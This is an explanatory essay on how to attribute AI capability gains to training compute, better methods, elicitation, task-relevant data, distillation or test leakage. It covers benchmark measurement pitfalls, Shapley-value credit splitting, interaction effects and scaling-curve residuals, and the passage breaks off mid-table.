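# Attributing an AI capability gain to scale, elicitation, training data or leakage

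## What a capability gain is and what can produce one

A capability gain is a rise in how well an AI system performs a task, compared with a named earlier system under stated test conditions. Attributing the gain means finding out what produced it. Suppose last year's model failed to repair a software fault that this year's model repairs. The developer may have spent more computing power on training, or found a training method that gets more out of the same computing power. Engineers may have connected the new model to better tools, while the model itself is hardly better than the old one. The training data may have included thousands of similar repairs, some perhaps written by a stronger model, or it may have included this exact repair. All five explanations fit the result, but they support different predictions. If more computing power produced the gain, adding still more will probably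 help again, including on other tasks. If the model had already seen the repair, its success is poor evidence that it can repair a different fault.

### Models, training and tests

Most of these systems are built on large language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; three English words make about four tokens, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of a neural network acts on the next. A training algorithm runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors.

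Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on a huge and varied body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but leaves its outputs unrefined. Post-training then refines the model, either by fine-tuning on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Developers usually combine the model with other software to form a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds an interface, web access and other components. Many tests are run on systems, and a system can improve while its model stays the same.

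Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six.

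Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

According to an exercise in *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 44 days for this computation. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts the same model's training compute just under 10²⁵ FLOP, which roughly agrees.

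When the formula is applied to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for any one token, N should count only the active part. A bigger problem is that many companies publish neither N nor D. Epoch AI's 90% interval is a factor of three in either direction for its confident estimates and about 31 for its speculative ones, which include GPT-4. A tenfold difference between two models with speculative estimates could therefore be due to estimation error alone. The usual figure also excludes compute for fine-tuning, which Epoch AI records separately, and the compute a model uses when it runs, which is not part of training. These omissions matter more than they used to because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

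A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, and the score is usually the share of tasks that the system gets right. SWE-bench Verified, which comes up often in disputes over AI progress, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and passes if the edited program passes a set of automatic tests. A change in the model, the software around it, the choice of problems or the tests can therefore affect the score.

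### Six candidate causes

The table lists what a developer can change. The last column gives what we would expect from the nature of each cause, but experiments do not always confirm these expectations.

| Cause | What changes | New weights? | Where the gain should carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | More training compute, through more parameters, more data or both | Yes | Widely, including tasks that nobody planned for |
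| More efficient training methods | More capability from each FLOP | Yes | Widely, if the method is a general one |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, scaffold or repeated sampling | No | To tasks where the same aids help |
| Task-relevant training data | Practice material of the same kind as the test | Yes | To tasks of that kind, and uncertainly beyond |
| Distillation | A stronger model's outputs as training material | Yes | About as far as those outputs range |
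| Leakage | Test questions or answers in the training data | Yes | Hardly at all |

Scaling up a model by doubling both its parameters and its training tokens multiplies training compute by four. The larger model tends to do better on many tasks at once, because its extra training is not aimed at any one task.

More efficient methods have a similar effect at a fixed C. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 36 innovations in the pretraining of just two model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers often express the size of such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. A method that improves a model as much as tripling its training compute would has a gain of 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain depends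 on which older method the new one is compared with.

Unlike the other causes, elicitation leaves the model's weights unchanged. An engineer may reword the prompt, let the model try a problem several times, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone shifts GPT-5's result by up to 11%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models long after release. A model's score at launch is therefore closer to a lower bound on what its weights can do than to a measurement of it.

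A capability gain can come from training on task-relevant data, which resembles the benchmark but does not contain its questions. This is legitimate, since a model meant to write good code should be trained on code. How much of recent progress came from such data is disputed. The essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that scaling explains part of the improvement in mathematics, but that most of it came from gathering high-quality datasets. The essay also describes a subtler effect, in which a model adapts to the type and format of a benchmark's questions and then performs disappointingly in ordinary use.

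Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on a stronger "teacher", can explain why the student improved but not why the teacher was good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot directly advance the best existing capability, because it needs a teacher that already has that capability. However, companies also train large models that they never release and use them to teach cheaper ones, as *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes. An outside observer therefore cannot rule out distillation even for the best model on the market.

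Leakage, or contamination, is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, either verbatim or reworded. In the most clear-cut case, the model reproduces an answer from its training data but fails on a new question of equal difficulty. Leakage can happen without any intent to cheat, because benchmarks circulate on the web, where most training text comes from.

### Gains that come from the test

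A score can also rise because the test changed, with no improvement in the system at all.

The number of attempts is the simplest case. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. Given three attempts, it has about a 94% chance of passing if one success is enough (1 − 0.4³), but about a 22% chance if all three must succeed (0.6³). A technical report from Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, tested GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o did no better than random guessing under a strict standard of correctness, but beat guessing under looser ones.

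The metric also affects how sudden a gain looks. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and only a fully correct answer counts. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems. At 95% per step, it solves about 60%. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. Our World in Data notes that some researchers explain the apparently abrupt arrival of new skills this way.

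Graders can reject correct solutions and accept inadequate ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that some automatic tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct repairs because they checked for overly specific details. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that four maintainers of the software projects concerned would have rejected many of the solutions that had passed. The maintainers covered only three of the twelve projects, but whatever the exact proportion, passing the tests and being good enough to use are different standards. A model's score depends on which one the grader applies.

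The choice of questions can also change a model's score. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators removed faulty problems from the benchmark to make SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the remaining problems, about double its earlier score. The model had not changed, so comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest a large capability gain.

The machine on which the test runs can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, the scaffold and the tasks of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 the same and loosened only the limits on memory and processing power. The score rose by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model began to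 succeed with approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. In practice, several such changes tend to happen at once. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified together and reran key models, and their scores improved significantly.

Some differences in benchmark scores are due to chance. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition used as a benchmark, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's output. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on the small benchmarks.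 A published gain of three points from a single run on such a test could therefore be due to chance alone.

### Where the categories overlap

The six causes can overlap, as fine-tuning shows. A model might score badly on an arithmetic test, then score well after a developer fine-tunes it on worked examples. The examples may have taught it arithmetic, or it may already have been able to do arithmetic and learned only to give its answers in the required form. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, stress that the starting score cannot distinguish the two cases, because a latent skill and an absent one can look identical from outside. They call the second case "eliciting", which is a broader use of the word than the one in the table, since fine-tuning changes the weights.

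Their proposal is to measure how much the model had to absorb. For each training example, take the model's loss before it trains on that example (the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so a large loss means a large surprise). Subtract the average loss of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ [loss on example i before training on it − test loss of the final model]

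The total, called the excess description length, counts the bits of usable information that moved from the examples into the weights. Teaching a model a new skill should take many more bits than eliciting one it already has. Experiments in *Bits That Count* support this, since a single example was sometimes enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. So few parameters can hardly hold a new skill, so much of that improvement probably came from abilities the model already had. But the amount of information is a matter of degree, and a single round of fine-tuning can both teach new skills and elicit existing ones.

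Reworded test questions blur another boundary, between practice and leakage. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on altered versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, as it might after legitimate practice, whereas merely memorising answers should have improved only the half used for training. The model did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, which suggests that what it learned was specific to MuSR, but this evidence is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the puzzles to begin with. When the experiment was repeated with MBPP, a set of programming problems, accuracy on a related benchmark rose from 55% to 67%. The worked solutions in the training examples came from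 a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiment also involved some distillation.

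## What it means to say that one factor caused a gain

A factor caused a gain if, without that factor and with everything else the same, the gain would have been smaller or absent. This definition is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so a list of the changes between two systems is not enough to show which one caused the gain. Epidemiologists use much the same definition. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a case of disease as an earlier event or condition without which the disease would not have occurred when it did, other conditions being fixed. A cause in this sense need not be enough by itself. A switch turns on a light only if the bulb, wiring and power supply all work, and people single out the switch mainly because it changed last.

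Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, turns the definition into a measurement:

strength of a cause = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

Here E is the size of the effect, such as a benchmark score. C₁ is the factor as it actually was, C₀ is a named alternative, and W is everything else, which must be the same in both terms. The size of the effect attributed to a factor depends on the alternative chosen. In Northcott's invented example, a farmer can buy better fertilizer or better plants. A large improvement in fertilizer adds 7.5 units of height and a modest improvement in breed adds 2.5, so fertilizer looks more important. But a modest improvement in fertilizer adds only 3 units and a complete change of breed adds 5, so with these alternatives breed looks more important. Similarly, "scale matters more than data" is incomplete without stating how much more compute and which other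 dataset.

The common claims about AI progress each imply a comparison:

| Claim | What to compare with the new system |
|---|---|
| Scale produced the gain | A model built by the same methods with the old amount of training compute |
| A better training method produced it | A model built by the old method with the same training compute |
| The prompt or scaffold produced it | The same weights with the old prompt or scaffold |
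| Practice on similar tasks produced it | The same model trained on other material instead |
| A stronger model's outputs produced it | The same model trained on equivalent material from another source |
| Leaked questions produced it | The same model trained without those questions |

In the fourth row, the developer replaces the practice material with other data. Deleting it without a replacement would reduce the number of training tokens and therefore training compute, so part of any drop in the score would be an effect of scale.

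### Experiments and inference from existing models

The most direct way to test whether a factor caused a gain is to build a system that differs only in that factor and compare the two. This takes fairly little compute for a prompt or a scaffold, because the weights stay the same and only the test has to run again. The other causes require training another model. Researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove or change one component, keep the others the same and measure the difference. Ablating six components one at a time takes seven systems, including the complete one. Testing every combination takes 2⁶, or 64, which gives researchers a strong reason to ablate only one at a time.

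Outsiders usually cannot retrain a company's model, so they compare existing models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It fits an equation that relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Any variation in scores that the equation leaves unexplained is treated as an effect of the individual model.

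The weakness of this approach is confounding, where something that varies with the suspected cause could produce the effect itself. A developer that can pay for more compute can probably also pay for better data, so the estimated effect of compute may include some of the effect of data. Giving every major developer its own term removes the differences that stay constant over time, but not those that grow as a company does. The dataset also relies on outside estimates of size and training data for many of the largest models. When Mertens and colleagues left those models out, compute was still the main driver among the top models. The finding therefore doesn't depend on those estimates, but it could still reflect confounding.

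An experiment handles confounding much better because the researcher decides what changes. Its result is still specific to the conditions W in which it ran, and other conditions can give a very different result.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer replaces a small model with a large one, and also starts asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. The scores on some benchmark are as follows (the numbers are invented):

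| | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5% | 5% |
| Large model | 15% | 55% |

The old system scores 5% and the new one scores 55%, a gain of 50 percentage points. How much of the gain is due to scale, and how much to prompting?

One approach starts from the old system and adds each factor alone. The large model with a plain prompt scores 15%, so scale adds 10 points. The small model with the step-by-step prompt still scores 5%, so prompting adds nothing. Together these effects account for 10 points of the 50-point gain.

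We can also start from the new system and remove each factor alone, as in an ablation. Going back to the small model lowers the score from 55% to 5%, so the effect of scale is 50 points. Going back to the plain prompt lowers the score to 15%, so the effect of prompting is 40. The effects add up to 90 points, although the whole gain was 50.

The cause of the trouble is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Its size is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

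(55 − 5) − (15 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 40 points

If we measure each factor by adding it alone, we miss these 40 points, and if we measure each by removing it alone, we count them twice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an interaction of this kind, in which efficiency gains depend strongly on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only to the extent that there is compute to exploit them.

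Removing a factor can also understate its contribution. Suppose a model can solve a problem with either of two tools. Removing one tool changes nothing, because the model uses the other, so one-at-a-time ablation would measure each tool's contribution as zero. Removing both would show that they mattered.

Epidemiologists have long known that the shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland give invented cancer rates of 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking (12 falls to 3) and 67% to alcohol (12 falls to 4). Both figures are correct because some cases needed both causes, and the sum of such shares has no upper limit. In the 1970s, US government scientists attributed up to 40% of cancer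 to people's work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol left too little cancer for work to explain that much, but this does not follow if one case can have several causes. For the same reason, showing that a model would lose 80% of its gain without its extra compute does not show that better data was responsible for at most 20%.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, forces the shares to add up. It takes every order in which the factors could arrive, records what each one adds on arrival, and averages the results:

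| Order | Scale adds | Prompting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, then prompting | 10 | 40 |
| Prompting, then scale | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

With n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and v(S) is the gain that the set produces by itself. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

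The methods credit scale with 10, 50 or 30 points, and prompting with 0, 40 or 20. All these numbers follow correctly from the same four scores. The methods differ only in how they treat the 40 points that need both factors, so testing the two models again would not settle which method to use.

The three methods suit different decisions. A developer who still has the old system and can make only one change should look at the effect of adding each factor alone, which is greater for the large model. Someone who wants to know what the new system depends on should look at the effects of removal. For example, a safety evaluator who tests the large model with a plain prompt will see a score of 15%, while a user with a better prompt can get 55%. Shapley values are useful when the parts have to add up to the whole, as in a bonus pool or a summary chart. They do not predict the result of any single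 change, since no single change in the example shifts the score by 30 or 20 points. None of the three methods predicts what a still larger model would score.

### Whether credit can be split at all

The case for the Shapley value rests on a proof that it is the only rule meeting four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. A factor that never adds anything must get nothing, and two factors that always add the same amount must get equal shares. If we add two payoffs together, such as points on two benchmarks, each factor's share of the sum must equal the sum of its shares of the separate payoffs. Anyone who accepts all four conditions therefore has to accept the shares of 30 and 20.

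*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows that this remains true even if the rule can consider other ways of reaching the same result, because the conditions force it to ignore them. In the example, scale would keep its 30 points even if a week of fine-tuning could have brought the small model to 55%. The paper also proves that fair credit can create bad incentives, because in some cases a contributor earns the most by choosing the method worth the least to everyone else. A fair division of past credit is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should do next.

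The objection to dividing a gain between two factors is that no division is possible when both are necessary. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) compares two kinds of work on a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, Lewontin considers it absurd to judge their shares of the work by the volumes of mortar and brick. Rothman and Greenland make the same point with a breed of fowl that develops yellow shanks only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. They see no reasonable way to assign part of the causation to the genes and part to the corn.

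Northcott replies that the problem comes from comparing each factor with its complete absence. A plant without genes and a plant without an environment both have a height of zero, so each factor seems responsible for the plant's entire height. The two effects differ once we compare each factor with a realistic alternative. In the invented data, using expensive fertilizer instead of average fertilizer adds 30 units to a plant's height, and using a genetically modified breed instead of a normal one adds 5.

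This reply is right about measuring effects, but I don't think it shows that shares exist. In Northcott's data the factors do not interact, and Lewontin already accepted that independent causes can have separate amounts. In the example above the factors do interact, and Northcott's formula gives 50 points for scale and 40 for prompting. Both are meaningful effects, but they are not parts of the total gain. Turning them into parts requires deciding how to allocate the 40 shared points, and the Shapley value's equal division is a convention.

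The convention's result also depends on how the analyst lists the factors. Suppose we count scale as two factors, more parameters and more training tokens, and neither helps without the other. The 10 points that need only scale go to those two. The 40 points that need all three factors are split equally, at 13.3 each. Scale's total rises to 36.7 and prompting's falls to 13.3. If we instead keep scale as one factor and split prompting into a new instruction and a higher limit on answer length, each useless without the other, scale falls to 23.3 and prompting rises to 26.7. Prompting now gets the larger share, even though the four original scores have not changed.

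*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) treats this as fraud. Someone who sells training data can register under two names and receive two-thirds of a payment instead of half. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem in explanations of a model's predictions. If two inputs carry identical information, every input's share depends on whether the analyst lists one or both. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the mathematics cannot replace causal reasoning about which factors are separate.

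Not dividing the interaction between the factors avoids the convention. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, attribute part of a joint effect to the interaction itself. In the example, this gives 10 points to scale alone, none to prompting alone and 40 to the combination. *Shapley Sets* (2023) similarly proposes giving interacting factors a single share as a group. The simplest option is to publish the four scores. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, recommend the equivalent for medical data, because readers can use the separate and joint effects to work out whichever comparison they need.

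### The unit can create or remove an interaction

The example so far has used percentage points, but researchers who fit trends often prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. The same percentage-point gain is larger in log-odds when the score is near 0% or 100%. Going from 5% to 15% is a gain of 1.21 in log-odds, while going from 45% to 55% is a gain of 0.40.

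In log-odds, the whole gain in the example is 3.15. Scale adds 1.21 if it comes before prompting and 3.15 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 2.18 and its share of the gain rises from 60% to 69%. The interaction remains because prompting helps only the large model, and no change of unit can make its effects on the two models equal.

When both factors help at every size, the interaction between them can disappear if scores are converted from percentages to log-odds. Suppose that step-by-step prompting takes a small model from 10% to 25% and a large model from 50% to 75%. In percentage points, prompting helps the large model more (25 against 15). But the odds triple for both models, from 1/9 to 1/3 and from 1 to 3, so there is no interaction in log-odds. If the large model reached only 70% with prompting, prompting would still help it more than the small model in percentage points (20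 against 15), but less in log-odds.

In real data too, whether two factors reinforce each other can depend on the unit of measurement. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) discusses a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Measured in percentage points, the joint effect is about three points larger than the sum of the separate effects. Measured in odds, the joint odds ratio is 20% smaller than the product of the separate odds ratios. The claim that prompting and scale reinforce each other is therefore incomplete without a unit.

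For most practical decisions, VanderWeele and Knol favour plain differences because they show how many people are affected. In the prompting example, a company with 100 tasks would complete 15 more with the small model and 25 more with the large one, regardless of how the odds change. Log-odds make more sense for a trend across many models, because a score cannot rise above 100%. In some cases the choice hardly matters. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculated Shapley shares for image-recognition models in both units, and the shares differed by less than three percentage points.

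The choice of models mattered far more in that study. Better algorithms received 65% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet, a 2012 model, to the later ResNet50, but 31% for the improvement from ResNet50 to BiT-L. The researchers estimated what each factor would have added by changing the inputs of an equation fitted to existing models. They did not train any new models, so the shares are only as accurate as the equation.

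### Variation across models and improvement in one model

Lewontin's paper was mainly about how biologists avoided the problem of interacting causes. They could not say how much of one person's height came from genes, so they asked how much of the variation in height across a population was associated with variation in genes. That is a different question, and although it can be answered, the answer holds only for the population they measured.

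In the invented example, the share of the variance that size or prompting explains depends on which combinations a laboratory tests, even if the models respond to both factors in the same way. Variance is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose one laboratory tests many small and large models, always with the step-by-step prompt. Its scores are all 5% or 55%, and size explains 100% of the variance. Another laboratory tests only large models, half of them with each prompt. Its scores are 15% or 55%, and prompting explains 100% of the variance. If a third laboratory tests all four combinations equally often, size explains 53%, prompting 24% and the interaction between them 24% (rounded).

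We also can't tell from a factor's share of the variance how much variance would remain if that factor were held fixed. Lewontin points out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance, and it does here. The variance across all four combinations is 425, but it rises to 625 if everyone uses the step-by-step prompt, which removes differences in prompting.

Mertens and colleagues report both kinds of share, and the two are very far apart. Across their 809 models, training compute explains 32% of the variance in scores. They also break down the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model early in their period, to GPT-4.5, the best one at the end. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds:

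| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Advantages of the particular developer | +0.3 |
| Effects of the individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

By this count, compute explains more than the entire improvement. This is consistent with the 32% figure for compute's share of the variance across the 809 models. Many of those models are variants of the same base models, so their scores can differ while their recorded compute is nearly identical, which lowers compute's share. The two leading models, by contrast, differ in compute by a factor of almost 5,000. Someone could therefore cite this study to claim either that compute "explains a third of AI performance" or that it "explains all of the progress at the frontier". The negative entry in the table means that GPT-4.5 did worse, relative to what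 the equation predicts from compute, release period and developer, than Llama 2 70B did.

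## Scaling curves and models that land off the trend

The negative entry for GPT-4.5 comes from comparing two residuals. A residual is the difference between a model's score and the score a scaling curve predicts. Its meaning depends on how the researcher fitted the curve and to which models.

### Fitting the curve

A benchmark score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line through scores and training compute eventually does both. Researchers therefore often fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

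score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × log₁₀ C

Here C is training compute, a moves the curve left or right, and b sets its steepness. The log-odds of the score, z, follows a straight line that rises by b with every tenfold increase in compute. Fitting the curve means finding the values of a and b that bring it closest to the observed scores. If b is 0.79, ten times more compute raises a score from 5% to 10%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. The curve needs a higher floor for multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options already earns about 25%. Faulty questions can also keep a perfect model below 100%.

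The cleanest data come from a model family, a set of models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Most families have only three to five members, which is too few for a reliable curve. Pooling several families gives more points, but the same compute produces different scores in different families.

### Pooling about 100 public models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to pool models from different families in one scaling analysis. Their main analysis covers 77 models from 21 families, all tested after pretraining alone, and they repeated it with fine-tuned models such as GPT-4.

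The study began with a table of every model's scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. It then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of benchmarks along which the models differ most. One combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasises mathematics and code, and a third that mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%. Three numbers per model can therefore replace the whole table with little loss of information.

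Next, they related these numbers to compute within each family:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is the model's position on the components, and each family has its own θ and ν. The fit for the main component was close, with compute explaining over 90% of the variation within a family. A single equation for all families then predicted the log-odds of success on a new task from S. To make the results easier to read, each model's predicted ability was converted into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

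In this scheme, families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, which seriously limits its use for attribution. The sample includes Phi models, trained on synthetic text, and StarCoder models, trained on code, and θ and ν absorb the effects of those choices along with any improvement in the training algorithm. An "efficient" family may have better methods, more relevant data or a good teacher model. The last equation does not use compute at all, so it works for GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published. For the same reason, an accurate prediction for GPT-4 is no evidence that compute produced its abilities.

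The method made good forecasts. Ruan and colleagues usually fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the performance of the 30 larger ones. On two benchmarks of agents, which act over many steps, they predicted GPT-4's score from models that scored more than 10 points lower. They also predicted how much larger models would gain from step-by-step prompting. They published their fitted equations in May 2024 and by September had tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. This test was stricter because nobody could have adjusted the equations to fit models that did not yet exist.

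### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly. Small models score near zero or at chance, and then a larger one succeeds. Researchers call these abilities emergent and disagree about whether the jumps are real.

One reason scores can jump suddenly is that the grading counts only complete answers, as in the ten-step problem. Partial credit, such as counting correct digits in a sum, would show the improvement much earlier. Gaps in compute between models also make the jump look sharper. Suppose the true curve is smooth but steep, adding 4 log-odds per tenfold compute, and reaches 50% at about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Models trained with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would score 0.2%, 12% and 88%. On a chart of only those three points, the last step looks like a breakthrough. Some jumps also fade once every model has had the same practice on the task.

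One good objection to explaining jumps away like this is that we can usually find some metric that makes a jump look smooth once we know where it happened. Partial credit is also of little use when a task is all or nothing, since a program with one wrong line may not run. The practical question is whether anyone could have predicted the jump.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether sudden gains can be predicted without changing the metric. They used results from weaker models to predict the accuracy of stronger ones on four tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent (three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian). The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cutoff for "weak" models to a quarter of its usual value because too many models below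 it were already nearly perfect. The method also requires a model's scores on other benchmarks, so it can't forecast a model's performance before the model is trained. Even so, a sudden jump is poor evidence of a new method or a leaked test, because more compute can produce the same pattern.

### How high the best models reach

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-curves to the top of the range of scores instead of the middle. Using about 5,000 existing results and 2,400 new ones, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. The fitting rule penalises a curve about 49 times as heavily for being too low as for being too high, which pushes it up to the edge of the data. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated limit was 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems,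 and 83% on an instruction-following test.

They then fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where later models kept scoring above the earlier curve. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% over the years covered, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Larger models cannot explain these rises, since the number of parameters is the same. More training tokens, better post-training, more practice material or leakage could each explain part of them.

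Zhang and colleagues again found that three components account for about 95% of the variation, but only the main one clearly rose with compute, whereas the earlier view was that all of the abilities grow with it. A residual from a compute curve should therefore be harder to interpret for a specialised skill than for general performance.

### Working out a residual

Percentage points are misleading near the ends of the S-curve, so it is better to measure a residual in log-odds:

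residual = log-odds of actual score − log-odds of predicted score

Dividing by the slope b gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. Suppose the curve predicts 40% for a model that actually scores 55%, and the slope is 0.79 log-odds per tenfold compute, roughly what the equation of Mertens and colleagues implies for MMLU-Pro:

ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.201 + 0.405 = 0.606

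0.606 / 0.79 = 0.767, and 10^0.767 ≈ 5.9

The model performs as well as the scaling trend predicts for a model with about 5.9 times its training compute. This multiplier measures how far the model is above the trend, and doesn't mean that any extra compute was used.

Converting a model's distance above the scaling curve into an equivalent amount of compute is sensitive to the curve's slope. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the slope separately for three generations of Llama models and got values from 0.12 to 0.20 units, on their own capability scale, for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. A model 0.3 units above the curve would look as if it had used 4.5 times its actual compute with the steepest slope, and 12 times with the shallowest.

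Errors in the compute estimate matter even more. Epoch AI's confident estimates are uncertain by a factor of three, which in the example puts the predicted score between 31% and 49%, so a score of 55% would still be above that range. A speculative estimate is uncertain by a factor of 31, which widens the range to between 17% and 68%, so 55% would fall within it.

Some models have no compute estimate that is independent of their benchmark scores. In the data notes to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the compute figures for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are estimated from those scores. Using such a figure to calculate a residual would be circular, because a model that scored unusually well would get a higher compute estimate and then appear to be on the trend.

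### What a positive residual can mean

Any of seven causes can put a model above the curve. The table lists a further test for each, but the expected result does not always rule out the other explanations.

| Reading | Further test | Result if the reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Test the model on many unrelated benchmarks | It is above the curve on most of them |
| Targeted data | Compare similar and unrelated benchmarks | It is above the curve mainly on similar tasks |
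| Leakage | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty | The advantage disappears |
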